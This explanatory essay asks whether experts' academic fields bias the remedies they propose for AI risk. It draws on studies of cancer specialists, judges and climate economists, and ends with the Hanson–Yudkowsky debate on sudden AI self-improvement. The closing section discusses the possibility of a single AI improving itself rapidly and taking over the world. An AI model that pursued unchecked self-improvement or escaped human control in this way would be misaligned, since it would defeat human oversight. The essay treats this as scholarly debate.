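# Whether experts' academic fields bias the solutions they propose to AI risk

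## What the claim says and what would show it to be true

AI risk is the chance of serious harm from artificial intelligence, whether through misuse, accidents, economic upheaval or the loss of human control over AI systems. People from many professions propose ways to reduce it, and their proposals often resemble their usual work. Economists write about taxes, lawyers about liability, and engineers about testing. Some observers suspect that these experts propose whatever solutions they already know, and that governments get worse advice as a result.

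In 2025, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes told a reader of his post *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* that he thought other fields shared the blind spots he saw in economics. He wrote that economists spend a lot of time on the automation of labour, so they often treat AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can do) as another case of it. He said that computer scientists work with today's language models, the programs behind chatbots, and often expect AGI to be like them, and that military people think about weapons and see AGI as another weapon. He added that economists were no more to blame than anyone else.

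Strictly, Byrnes's remark is about what experts think AGI *is*, which then influences the remedies they propose. Someone who pictures a weapon will probably think of arms control, and someone who pictures a labour-saving machine will think of retraining and taxes. This is called disciplinary framing. A field's concepts and methods determine what counts as the problem, and so which solutions come to mind. Byrnes was reporting an impression from reading and conversation, without counting cases.

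### The law of the instrument

Byrnes borrowed the old saying about hammers and nails. Quote Investigator's *Mark Twain?*, a history of the saying, traces it to the philosopher Abraham Kaplan, who told a conference of education researchers in February 1962 that a method does not suit every problem just because it is handy or someone has trained in it. In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), Kaplan called the tendency to overuse a familiar method the law of the instrument, and wrote that a small boy with a hammer "will find that everything he encounters needs pounding". The psychologist Abraham Maslow supplied the familiar wording in *The Psychology of Science* (1966). He recalled an automatic car wash that cleaned cars beautifully but treated anything else that got into it as a car, and supposed that people whose only tool is a hammer are tempted to treat everything as a nail.

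Kaplan's less famous but more useful illustration, reproduced in the blog post *Give a Small Boy a Hammer* (2011), describes several psychologists who have to select candidates for pilot training. One holds long interviews, another uses projective tests (which ask people to interpret ambiguous material), and a third runs statistics on questionnaires. A fourth says the problem is a practical one, beyond the reach of psychology. The instrument in Kaplan's law is therefore a method, and one field can contain several. A comparison of economists with lawyers could miss the effect if the split is between people who build models and people who study cases, since each field contains both kinds.

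Kaplan also did not think the law of the instrument was wholly bad. Following the philosopher Charles Peirce, he thought people should push an idea as far as they can and leave it to others to restrain them. He objected only when enthusiasts for one technique refused to count the others as science. He did think training produces a "trained incapacity", meaning that the better people know one way of doing something, the harder they find it to learn another.

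### One hazard, five descriptions

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether to release Claude Mythos, an AI model with an unusual ability to find security flaws in software. The possible harms would fall mostly on people outside the company. Anthropic held the model back from the public and gave access to selected partners. Experts from five fields might describe this kind of decision as follows.

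- An economist would say that the company does not pay for the harm it causes to others and will therefore release too readily, and would propose a tax that makes it pay.
- A tort lawyer, whose subject is compensation for injuries, would ask who owes what to the people the model hurts, and would propose a liability rule that gives the company a reason to take care.
- A safety engineer would trace the chain of events that leads from release to injury, and would put barriers along it and hold the release until tests showed that they worked.
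- A machine-learning researcher would say that the model may have learned abilities or habits that its makers did not intend and cannot reliably detect, and would propose better training methods and better tests of the model itself.
- A sociologist would describe an organisation racing its rivals with nobody outside it in a position to object, and would propose to change who takes the decision.

All five descriptions can be true of the same release. The remedies are also partly compatible, though they can interfere with each other. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. If so, the lawyer's remedy leaves the safety engineer with less of the information that the engineer's remedy depends on.

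Real experts fit these sketches unevenly. The law professor Gabriel Weil fits his closely. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, activities for which people must pay for injuries even if they took reasonable precautions. Tshilidzi Marwala, in United Nations University's *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately* (2026), describes the same division by field after a self-driving car crashes or an AI system misses a cancer. Lawyers discuss liability, technologists discuss design and ethicists discuss morality, and these discussions seldom connect. But people outside sociology also describe the problem as the sociologist does. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to rate 24 risks, and the experts rated competition that pushes developers towards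 unsafe releases among the most severe. They also judged users and the public most vulnerable, and developers and governance bodies most responsible. Persuasion's *The Case for AI Regulation* complains in similar terms that Anthropic decided alone what to do about Mythos.

Economists are the most instructive case because some of them start from the description above and reach a different solution. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a household that can avoid the harm an AI product does to its own users by not buying it. The household cannot avoid the harm from other people's use, which the developer does not fully count. The textbook answer is a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm done to others. But the three economists assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and that the regulator cannot see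 how optimistic. A developer who thinks harm very unlikely expects to pay very little tax, and so releases the product. The tax falls short because the regulator would have to know the developer's beliefs to correct for this. The economists instead propose a two-stage approval process that a safety engineer would recognise. The regulator either permits release or first orders a trial on a limited group of users, then uses the results to decide whether the product may go further.

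In November 2023 the same three economists had recommended a different remedy. Their earlier paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), found that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough, but that combining compulsory testing with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. Their field can't explain the change in remedy because it was the same for both papers.

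*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the lawyer's tool, liability, by a shorter argument. In its model, a company that deploys AI bears a share θ of the damage its unchecked errors cause, and each extra unit of checking costs more than the last. The company checks until one more unit costs as much as it saves the company. If θ is 1, the company checks as much as society would want. If θ is below 1, it checks too little. Strict liability and compulsory insurance both raise θ, so the paper favours both. These papers keep the economist's usual description of the problem much more than the economist's usual remedy. They are only a few papers, but they are a reason to doubt that a field determines its members' conclusions.

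### Four steps, and the evidence each needs

"Experts' fields bias their proposals" packs four statements together. Someone can accept one of them and reject the next.

| Step | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Experts from different fields propose different remedies. | Experts rank the same list of remedies, and the rankings differ more between fields than within them. | Colleagues disagree with one another as much as they disagree with outsiders. |
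| 2. The field explains the difference, and not evidence, employer, values or expectations about AI. | The gap persists among experts who are alike in those other respects. | The gap closes when researchers compare like with like. |
| 3. The field does this by training people, not by attracting people who already thought that way. | Students move towards their field's remedies as they study, and similar students elsewhere do not. | New students already differ as much as professors do. |
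| 4. The proposals are worse for it. | Experts put their own remedy first where results, or evidence that all sides accept, favour another. | Specialists choose as well as people with no stake in any of the tools. |

Published papers are poor evidence for the first step, although they are commonly used. A tax specialist who thinks licensing matters more may still write about taxes, because that is where they can contribute. Researchers need experts to rank the same set of options. They also need several experts from each field, because a study with only one computer scientist could not separate the field's influence from that person's own views. Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, but Guerreiro and colleagues point out that Hinton warns of threats to humanity that LeCun and Sutton have dismissed as overblown.

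The second step is open to rival explanations. One reader of *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* objected that the real disagreement was about whether superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is plausible within a decade or so. The reader added that doubt about this is the mainstream view in almost every academic field, not just economics. Byrnes replied that the disagreement did not depend on the date. People already plan for the climate of 2050 and 2100, so an economist who truly expected superintelligence in fifty years would already treat it as central.

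Even if experts' expectations about AI determine which remedies they prefer, their fields may still bias them by shaping those expectations. As an invented example, suppose that in every field, 60% of the experts who expect only modest AI prefer a tax to a licence, compared with 20% of those who expect AGI soon. Suppose also that three quarters of economists expect modest AI, but only one quarter of computer scientists do, and the rest expect AGI soon. Then 50% of economists and 30% of computer scientists prefer the tax, but this gap of 20 points disappears when we compare people with the same expectations. That could be because the field had no effect. But if studying economics led the economists to expect modest AI, the field caused the whole gap and the comparison hides it. The figures are the same in both cases, so we could only tell them apart by finding out whether people held their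 expectations before they entered the field. Comparing people with the same type of employer raises the same difficulty, since a degree often determines who offers someone a job.

Policy may also influence research. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) argues that governments' preference for sorting AI systems by risk has steered researchers towards classification and benchmarks, and away from studying how organisations adapt to rules or game them. If that is right, some experts propose what they do because regulators created a demand for it.

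Economists' views on AI could come from a training effect, where education or practice in the field produces the views, or from a selection effect, where certain people choose the field and bring their views with them. The discussion under Byrnes's post contains testimony on both sides but little other evidence. An economist there agreed with Byrnes and described the profession as "brainwashed" about what capital does for workers. Another commenter replied that Byrnes had not shown that studying economics produced the blind spot. That objection is right about the evidence, because economists looking back cannot know what they would have believed after a law degree, and both effects would feel the same to them. The cleanest test would compare applicants who narrowly won a place on a course with applicants who narrowly missed one, and ask both groups about AI some years later.

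A minister who appoints ten economists to a panel gets the same leaning whether economics shaped their views or attracted people who already held them. The distinction matters a great deal to a university that wants to change its curriculum, because new courses can't undo a selection effect.

The last step needs a measure from outside the field, and there is little to use for AI's gravest risks because nobody can count catastrophes that have not happened. Past technologies provide some evidence. The World Economic Forum's *Designing AI for humanity* (2025) cites diesel cars, whose backers failed to consider health damage already evident from data on respiratory illness, and genetically modified crops, where a social scientist might have foreseen the loss of public support. These are plausible cases of a field's blind spot doing harm. However, the article covers them in only a few sentences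 and does not show that the people responsible overlooked the problems because of their training, since cost or politics may be enough to explain what they did.

### Bias and the division of labour

Disciplinary bias means ranking a remedy above its rivals *because* it belongs to one's own field, when the evidence does not support the ranking. An expert who recommends their own field's remedy may instead be drawing on expertise, since they know more about it than other people do, including where it works. Experts may also divide the labour, each developing the remedy they know best without claiming that it is better than the others.

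Ramakrishnan clearly illustrates the division of labour. In a long article on tort law, he defends negligence (liability for failing to take reasonable care) as the main basis for suits over AI models and suggests how courts should extend it. But he concludes that liability after the event is inadequate alone and in some respects perverse, and he calls for regulation before harm occurs. A reader who saw only the title would have taken him for a tort scholar promoting his own field. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, similarly call taxes a complement to other tools and a poor fit for harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

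Suppose an economist accepts the assumptions of the 2026 paper by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, including that developers are too optimistic and that regulators cannot see by how much. Asked to choose between a tax and staged approval for a risky new model, the economist still prefers the tax, offers no further evidence, and explains that this is how one deals with harm to third parties. This would show bias, because the preference rests on the habit of the field rather than on evidence. If the economist had instead given a reason, such as that the approval agency would be slow or that companies would capture it, this would be an ordinary disagreement and not a sign of bias.

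An economist might propose a tax because of bias or simply because taxes are their specialty, and the resulting paper can look the same either way. To tell the difference, one has to ask the economist to rank the tax against other remedies, and then ask what finding would change the ranking. Even unbiased specialists can leave a government badly advised if nobody has the job of fitting their work together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop about estimating AI risks, says that specialist knowledge is indispensable, but that someone has to interpret it in light of the whole chain of events that ends in harm, and that the people who can do this are not always the specialists.

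## Evidence from cancer doctors, judges and climate experts

Researchers have studied how training shapes expert advice in medicine, law and climate policy for longer than in AI, and some of them had far better data. Two kinds of doctor treat early prostate cancer in different ways, and a large randomised trial has compared the treatments. Hundreds of American judges took the same economics course, on dates that depended partly on how quickly they applied. Economists and natural scientists have estimated the damage from the same amount of warming. No case covers all four steps of the claim, from different remedies to worse ones, but each allows a fairly direct test of at least one step.

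### Urologists and radiation oncologists

When prostate cancer has not spread beyond the gland, a urologist can remove the gland, a radiation oncologist can irradiate it, or doctors can monitor the cancer and treat it only if it grows. For *Comparison of recommendations by urologists and radiation oncologists*, Fowler, Collins and colleagues (2000) posted a questionnaire to a random sample of American specialists in 1998, and 504 urologists and 559 radiation oncologists replied. For a man with a moderately aggressive tumour and more than ten years to live, 93% of the urologists preferred surgery, while 72% of the radiation oncologists thought surgery and radiotherapy were equivalent. For most types of tumour, both groups were significantly more likely to recommend their own treatment than the other one.

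Unlike the urologists, most of the radiation oncologists declined to rank the two treatments for this particular man, so they showed no bias about him. According to *Two Specialists, Two Recommendations* (Delaney, Sisco-Taylor and colleagues, 2022), most urologists in the 1998 survey believed that surgery kept more patients alive, while most radiation oncologists believed that the two treatments did equally well. Side effects don't seem to explain the disagreement, because both groups reported giving patients similar estimates of the risk of complications.

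Because doctors may advise a real patient differently from an imaginary one in a questionnaire, Delaney and colleagues used recordings of real consultations. Each of the 108 patients had seen both a urologist and a radiation oncologist at a university hospital in the American Midwest between 2010 and 2014. Coders read the transcripts and noted which treatment each doctor recommended most strongly, allowing for ties. Urologists recommended surgery in 79% of cases and radiation in 31%. Radiation oncologists recommended radiation in 68% and surgery in 57%. The two doctors gave matching advice to 33 of the men.

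Differences between patients cannot explain that gap, since both doctors were advising the same man about the same tumour. But the low number of matches makes the conflict look worse than it was, because Delaney and colleagues counted a match only if the doctors' top choices were identical. For 23 men, the urologist recommended surgery and the radiation oncologist called surgery and radiation equally good, which counted as a mismatch. Only 14 men heard one doctor recommend surgery alone and the other recommend radiation alone. The specialists also recommended monitoring, which involves neither speciality's main tool, about equally often (31% and 35%).

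A randomised trial can test whether either preference had a basis in survival. The British ProtecT trial randomly assigned 1,643 men with localised prostate cancer to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy. *Fifteen-Year Outcomes after Monitoring, Surgery, or Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues, 2023) gives the results after a median of 15 years.

| Assigned to | Men | Died of prostate cancer | Cancer spread to other parts of the body |
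|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 545 | 17 (3.1%) | 51 (9.4%) |
| Surgery | 553 | 12 (2.2%) | 26 (4.7%) |
| Radiotherapy | 545 | 16 (2.9%) | 27 (5.0%) |

Surgery and radiotherapy differed by four deaths, which could easily be due to chance. Deaths from all causes were also similar, at about 22% overall. On survival, then, the radiation oncologists who called the treatments equivalent in 1998 were right, and the urologists had no good reason to prefer surgery.

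The doctors in both studies gave their advice before ProtecT's ten-year results came out in 2016, so they could not have taken those results into account. Still, 93% is a very high level of agreement on a question that no good trial had settled, and the doctors in the other speciality did not share the urologists' confidence. I think this is fairly strong evidence of bias in the group, though we can't tell from it which urologists had other reasons for their advice.

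The trial also suggests that both specialities had been too reluctant to delay treatment, which a patient would not have discovered by asking each for an opinion. In 1998 neither group favoured watchful waiting, except for some men with less than ten years to live and very mild cancers. Yet few of the monitored men in ProtecT died of prostate cancer. The cancer spread in about twice as many of them as in the treated groups, and most eventually had surgery or radiotherapy, but many men in the 1990s could probably have put off treatment, and its side effects, for years. By 2010–14 about a third of the recommendations in both specialities included monitoring, which suggests that doctors can come to accept an option other than their own speciality's treatment or the other's.

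### Payment as a rival explanation

Many American doctors earn a fee for each procedure, so a urologist who sends a patient to a colleague for radiation usually loses the fee for operating. That incentive could produce the pattern in both studies even if training had no influence.

In *Urologists' Use of Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy for Prostate Cancer* (2013), the economist Jean Mitchell tested this by comparing urology practices that bought their own radiation equipment with practices that did not. The buyers began to profit from radiation as well as surgery. Their urologists used intensity-modulated radiation for 13% of their patients before the purchase and 32% afterwards. Over the same period, the figure for the other urologists rose only from 14% to 16%. The buyers' medical training had not changed, so it can't account for the increase. Some of them may have bought the equipment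 because they already wanted to use more radiation, but the income probably contributed.

Other evidence is harder to explain by fees. Delaney and colleagues cite earlier research in which urologists and radiation oncologists differed over the treatment they would choose for themselves. A urologist with prostate cancer earns nothing from his own operation, so at least part of the preference is sincere. A doctor who only wanted fees would also have little reason to recommend monitoring to a third of patients. But fees can also produce sincere belief, if a surgeon who earns his living by operating comes to believe in operations over his career. Delaney and colleagues collected the doctors' ages and years since training, but not how the hospital paid them, so their study cannot measure how much of the gap is due to money.

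In AI policy, too, it is hard to separate the influence of experts' fields from that of their employers' interests. A machine-learning researcher at an AI company and a law professor at a university differ in both field and employer. Mitchell's comparison worked because the pay changed while the profession stayed the same. A similar comparison for AI experts could follow researchers who move between companies and universities.

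### Judges who studied economics for two weeks

The cancer studies also don't rule out selection, since medical students who already like operating may become surgeons. A better test would use people who learn a new field after starting their careers, at dates that have little to do with their opinions. A course for American federal judges comes close to meeting these conditions.

Henry Manne, an early advocate of using economics in law, started the course in 1976. Judges spent two weeks at a beachside hotel studying subjects such as supply and demand, property rights, regulation and basic statistics. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the Supreme Court, wrote that the teaching was "far more intense than the Florida sun". Businesses and conservative foundations paid for much of the course. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended,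 including many appointed by Democratic presidents.

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, used this course to test whether economics changes judges' decisions. They compared judges who attended in different years, because the rulings of judges who attended and judges who never did already differed, and were changing at different speeds, before the course. The organisers admitted judges in the order they applied, and from 1977 until the late 1980s the course was oversubscribed, so later applicants had to wait for another session. The party of the president who appointed a judge helped predict whether the judge attended, but not when.

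Leaving out some controls, their model is

Y = α(judge) + α(court, year) + γZ + error

where Y is a feature of a decision, such as a vote against a regulator. The term α(judge) is the judge's own usual level, and α(court, year) is whatever was typical of that court in that year. Z is 0 before the judge takes the course and 1 afterwards, so γ is the change that goes with the course. As an invented example, suppose that judge A attends in 1980 and judge B, on the same court, in 1986. Between 1978 and 1982, A's votes against regulators rise from 40% to 50%, and B's rise from 38% to 41%. B had not yet taken the course, so the court seems to have moved 3 points by itself, and the estimate for the course is 10 minus 3, or 7 points. Courts assign cases largely at random, which makes it unlikely that the trained judges were just hearing different cases.

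Ash and colleagues first checked whether judges began to write like economists. They measured how close the words in each appeal opinion were to terms such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". After the course, judges' use of such language rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, and by about half a standard deviation in the early years, when these ideas were newer to them. Their use of statistical language did not increase, so they seem to have retained the economic concepts but not the statistics.

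After the course, judges also became about 15 percent more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies. In a smaller set of hand-coded cases, conservative votes rose by 30 percentage points in labour and regulation cases but did not rise in others, though the small sample makes the size of that effect unreliable. In the trial courts, judges who had taken the course became more likely to send convicted defendants to prison, but for drug crimes the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant. Friedman liked to begin his lectures with the case for legalising drugs. If the judges had simply been growing more conservative with age, we would expect them to get tougher on drug crimes too.

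These results have weaknesses. In most versions of the analysis of votes on regulators, the judges' behaviour was already shifting in the three years before they attended. The shift disappears under several reasonable adjustments, but Ash and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out that some judges enrolled when they were already changing their minds. They have a similar reservation about the prison results. The effects on regulatory votes and on language also disappear when the analysis gives equal weight to each case instead of to each judge's year of work. By design, the comparison also cannot show how attending would affect judges who never wanted to go.

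Even so, I think this is the best evidence from the three cases that training can change what professionals decide. The judges were experienced, had jobs for life and had already studied law for years, yet two weeks of training apparently changed their decisions. An economics degree takes much longer, although the people who choose one may already agree with much of what it teaches.

It is less clear that economics itself, rather than a particular school of economists, had this effect. The course drew on the Chicago School, which was sceptical of regulation. George Priest, who taught on it, recalled that the liberal economists had to lecture on topics far from their own, and remarked that a liberal who teaches supply and demand is "hardly dangerous". Other economics lessons have had different effects. In an experiment by Stefanie Stantcheva that Ash and colleagues cite, people supported progressive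 taxes more after watching a short video on the trade-offs between redistribution and efficiency. To predict an economist's advice, it probably helps to know which kind of economics they learned.

A training effect doesn't prove bias either, because a judge who learns that a rule has drawbacks they had overlooked *should* decide some cases differently. Ash and colleagues cite Baye and Wright (2011), who found that losing parties were less likely to appeal against antitrust decisions by judges with economics training. Those decisions may have been better, or the losing parties may have seen less hope of winning in appeal courts where many judges had taken similar courses. No trial like ProtecT exists for rulings on labour law, because people disagree about what a good ruling is.

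### Economists and natural scientists on climate damage

Climate experts, like AI experts, have to estimate harm that mostly lies in the future. In *Expert opinion on climate change*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (1994) interviewed 19 of them, counting himself, about the likely cost of global warming. The group included ten economists, four other social scientists and five natural scientists and engineers. He asked for a low estimate, a best guess and a high estimate of the loss of world output under several scenarios. One climate scientist refused to give figures. He marvelled that economists would estimate economic damage from a single global temperature, which he said describes the climate very poorly.

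Roughgarden and Schneider (1999), in *Climate Change Policy*, reprint the answers of the other 18, with averages for each group.

| Group | Loss of world output from 3°C of warming by 2090 | Loss from 6°C by 2090 |
|---|---|---|
| Natural scientists | 13.0% | 38.5% |
| Environmental economists | 6.6% | 13.3% |
| Other social scientists, mostly mainstream economists | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| All 18 | 3.6% | 10.4% |

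In a survey that people often cite as proof of a gulf between the disciplines, natural scientists expected almost nine times as much damage from 3°C of warming as mainstream economists did. But the averages come from very few people. The natural scientists' average of 13% fits the individual answers only if it comes from two people, who said 21% and 5%. The environmental economists must likewise be three people, who said 16.3%, 1.9% and 1.5%. Without the 16.3% answer, their estimates are about the same as the mainstream economists'.

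The gap is probably still more than luck. Both natural scientists gave answers among the three highest of the 18. If field made no difference, the chance of this would be 3 in 153, or about 2%. But Nordhaus chose the participants by hand, and a different pair of scientists could have given a very different average. The ratio also varies by source. Keen, Lenton and colleagues (2021), in *Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change*, say that the scientists expected 30 times as much damage as the economists. That figure comes from a passage where Nordhaus discusses calamitous outcomes, so he may have meant the risk of a catastrophe and not the best guess.

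Part of the disagreement was about what counts as damage, which is a fairly clear case of disciplinary framing. Roughgarden and Schneider found that the experts who expected large losses also tended to place more of them outside the standard national accounts, in things that people do not buy and sell. One economist told Nordhaus that the existence of species was irrelevant to his answer: "I don't care about ants except for drugs." Another expert warned that the loss of genetic diversity could make tropical countries much poorer. More temperature data would not have settled this, because the economist had left out something that other people value and was not wrong about the climate.

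Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, called DICE, calculates the best carbon tax by weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. When Roughgarden and Schneider replaced its damage estimates with the natural scientists' median figures, the recommended tax was about six times as high. Both runs recommended a carbon tax, whereas the prostate specialists favoured different treatments. The climate case therefore shows how a field can affect advice through its estimate of the danger alone.

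### What economists thought two decades later

Howard and Sylvan (2015), in *Expert Consensus on the Economics of Climate Change*, ran a much larger survey. They invited everyone they could find who had published on climate change in a leading economics or environmental economics journal since 1994, and 365 people replied. Their median estimate of the loss from 3°C of warming by 2090 was 5.5% of world output and their mean estimate was 10.2%, compared with 1.9% and 3.6% among all of Nordhaus's experts, including the scientists. Their median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a lasting loss of at least a quarter of world income, was 10%, compared with 0.5% in Nordhaus's survey.

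Some economists surely changed their minds, but the two studies also sampled different groups. Most of the economists Nordhaus interviewed worked mainly on other subjects, whereas Howard and Sylvan looked for people who had published on the climate. Only about a third of those invited replied, and worried economists may have been more likely to answer. Howard and Sylvan also surveyed no natural scientists, so we do not know whether the gap between the fields closed or scientists had become more worried too. A follow-up by the Institute for Policy Integrity (2021), where both Howard and Sylvan work, found broad agreement among 738 economists that cutting net emissions to zero by mid-century was likely to be worth the cost. At the least, training in economics does not necessarily lead people to the low estimates of 1994.

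Their preferred tool changed much less. In 2015, 75% of the respondents said that a carbon tax or permit trading across states was the most efficient way for American states to meet new federal limits on power-station emissions. This may reflect expertise rather than the law of the instrument, since Howard and Sylvan asked which method was most *efficient*, and economists have real expertise on that question. Madison Condon, a law professor, complains in *Damage Functions (Or Why I Am Mad at Economists)* that economists' attachment to the carbon tax held back climate policy for years. That complaint is about what politicians could get passed, and a tax can be a poor thing to campaign for even if it is the cheapest way to cut emissions.

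Howard and Sylvan describe a panel of 18 economists whom the US Government Accountability Office consulted in 2008. All 18 thought Congress should consider putting a price on emissions, and 14 also recommended other measures, such as research into cleaner technology. Their recommendations fit a division of labour at least as well as they fit bias.

### The charge that economists got the science wrong

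Keen and colleagues go further than most critics, arguing that the low damage estimates came from bad methods that economists accepted from one another. Their team includes climate scientists, but Steve Keen is an economist, so the dispute is not purely between disciplines.

Keen and colleagues criticize a 1991 paper in which Nordhaus estimated that about 87% of American output came from sectors that warming would hardly affect, including manufacturing, finance and most services, partly because such work takes place in controlled environments. They reply that floods and fires also reach factories, that workers need somewhere habitable to live, and that industry depends on farms and power grids. They also object to using comparisons between today's hot and cold regions to predict what happens when the whole world warms. Florida can prosper in the heat partly because it buys grain from Iowa,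 which it can't do if Iowa's harvest fails.

Their most specific accusation concerns tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes in a way that is hard to reverse. Nordhaus cited a 2008 review by Timothy Lenton and others, and said it had found no critical tipping points within 300 years below 3°C of warming. Lenton is one of Keen's co-authors, and the team says Nordhaus misread the review. It listed Arctic summer sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet as systems that could tip at 2°C or less. The 300 years was how long Greenland's ice would take to melt once the process had begun, not how long it would take to begin. The passages the team sets side by side seem to support this reading. If the team is right, a leading economist overlooked a danger because he misunderstood evidence from another field. This is close to what the fourth step requires, although a single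 misreading may not be due to his training.

Keen and colleagues suggest how training could have contributed. Many economists accept Milton Friedman's view that one should judge a theory by its predictions and not by whether its assumptions are realistic. Referees with that habit might have let through the assumption that indoor work is safe from climate change. But a prediction about 2090 cannot be checked until 2090, so if nobody may question the assumptions, very little can be checked now. This explanation is plausible, but Keen and colleagues offer it as a possibility, and they did not examine any referees' reports. They also mention groupthink, which could occur in any discipline. The economist Richard Tol, who produced some of the estimates himself, described the researchers as a small, close-knit group who might be prone to it.

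Some economists have since tried to include tipping points. In *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*, Dietz, Rising and colleagues (2021) estimated that tipping points raise the social cost of carbon, the total damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide, by about 25%. Keen and several co-authors wrote to the journal that this was still much too low. Dietz and colleagues replied that their modelling was informative even if the estimate was probably a lower bound. Keen and colleagues prefer another study, which put tipping-point probabilities from climate scientists into DICE and got a social cost of carbon more than eight times as high. Both sides now accept that leaving out tipping points understates the damage, but they still disagree widely about how much.

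Condon's essay also shows that economists don't all reach the same conclusions about climate policy. Martin Weitzman, an economist like Nordhaus, argued that the small and unknown chance of a climate catastrophe justified spending a great deal immediately. The two had access to the same science but disagreed about how to treat extreme risks and how much weight to give the future.

### Philosophers who agree with economists

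Climate models use a discount rate to set how much less a cost counts the later it falls. At 3% a year, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $5 today, and at 1.5% as about $23. Small changes in this rate can matter more than experts' disagreement about damage. Roughgarden and Schneider halved the part of the rate in DICE that favours present people simply because they come first. This raised the recommended emission cuts by more than replacing the experts' median damage estimates with the high ones did.

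Nesje, Drupp and colleagues (2023) asked philosophers about discounting and compared their answers with economists' answers. They reported the result in their title, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. The agreement may be surprising, since one might expect moral philosophers to reject the way economists discount the future and so to want much faster emissions cuts.

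A standard formula shows how this can happen. Economists often write the discount rate as r = ρ + ηg. Here ρ is the extra weight on the present just because it is the present, g is the growth rate of people's consumption, and η is how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Suppose that consumption grows by 1% a year. An expert who sets ρ at 1% and η at 1 gets a discount rate of 2%. Another expert thinks it wrong to favour the present at all and sets ρ at zero, but cares more about the gap between poor and rich people and sets η at 2. That expert also gets 2%. (These numbers are invented, and I am not suggesting that either expert is the typical economist or philosopher.)

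The two experts' different reasons lead them to recommend the same policies, but would lead to different discount rates if growth stopped. The expert with ρ at 1% would then discount the future at 1% a year, and the other would not discount it at all.

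## Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky on how suddenly AI would advance

For about a month in late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would take over the world. They called the sudden jump "foom". Hanson is an economist at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The two argued openly about whose concepts suited the problem, whereas experts who disagree about AI often leave their assumptions unstated.

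According to Hanson, he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed about the chance that one AI written by programmers would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. Hanson put it below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

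### Hanson's argument from past growth

Hanson had published his own forecast, *Economics Of The Singularity*, in IEEE Spectrum that June. He divided human history into eras of roughly steady growth, separated by sudden accelerations.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed compared with the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times as fast |
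| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times as fast |

The figure for hunting and gathering comes from population. Hanson estimated that our ancestors grew from about 10,000 to about 4 million over 2 million years, which is between eight and nine doublings. If the next acceleration resembled the last two, he wrote, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. (Dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 actually gives about three months and three weeks, so his forecast is somewhat faster than his own factors imply.)

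Hanson knew that two accelerations are very little data. He wrote that it would be foolish either to ignore the pattern or to confidently expect it to continue. During the debate, he put the chance that the pattern would break at between a quarter and a half.

Hanson thought that only a replacement for human labour could speed up growth so much, since wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, far more than any single industry. His best guess for the replacement was emulations, which are computer copies of scanned human brains. But he did not expect one machine to pull ahead of the rest. He argued that big systems improve through many small innovations, mostly by the people who build and use them, so the gains tend to spread.

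Hanson's favourite example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate video conferencing and hypertext, decades before most people had heard of either. It then lost most of its funding and broke up. Hanson asked why a small group of AIs should do better when a team with such a head start had not even become unusually productive.

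### Yudkowsky's argument from self-improvement

Yudkowsky found the comparison with Engelbart astonishing, because Engelbart's tools had not changed their users' brains, whereas an AI might redesign the system it thinks with. He argued that trends fail when their causes change. Moore's law, the long exponential improvement in computer chips, held while human engineers designed the chips. If minds running a million times faster took over the work, he saw no reason to expect the trend to continue at the same pace.

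Yudkowsky used a bond to explain how feedback changes growth. If an investor spends the interest every year, the total interest received grows linearly, y = mt. If the investor reinvests it, the holding grows in proportion to its size, dy/dt = my, which gives exponential growth. He argued that human knowledge already builds on itself, but the brains that produce it have hardly changed in ten thousand years. A self-improving AI would also improve the intelligence that produces the knowledge, a feedback loop with no precedent in history.

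An AI that improves itself will not necessarily improve explosively. As an invented example, suppose that each improvement lets an AI find k more of the same size. If k is 0.5, one improvement leads to a total of two, counting itself, before the process stops. If k is 0.9, the total is ten. If k is above 1, the improvements keep multiplying until something limits them. Yudkowsky expected a self-improving AI either to stall or to improve explosively, because returns would have to diminish at almost exactly the right rate for it to improve at a pace people could follow.

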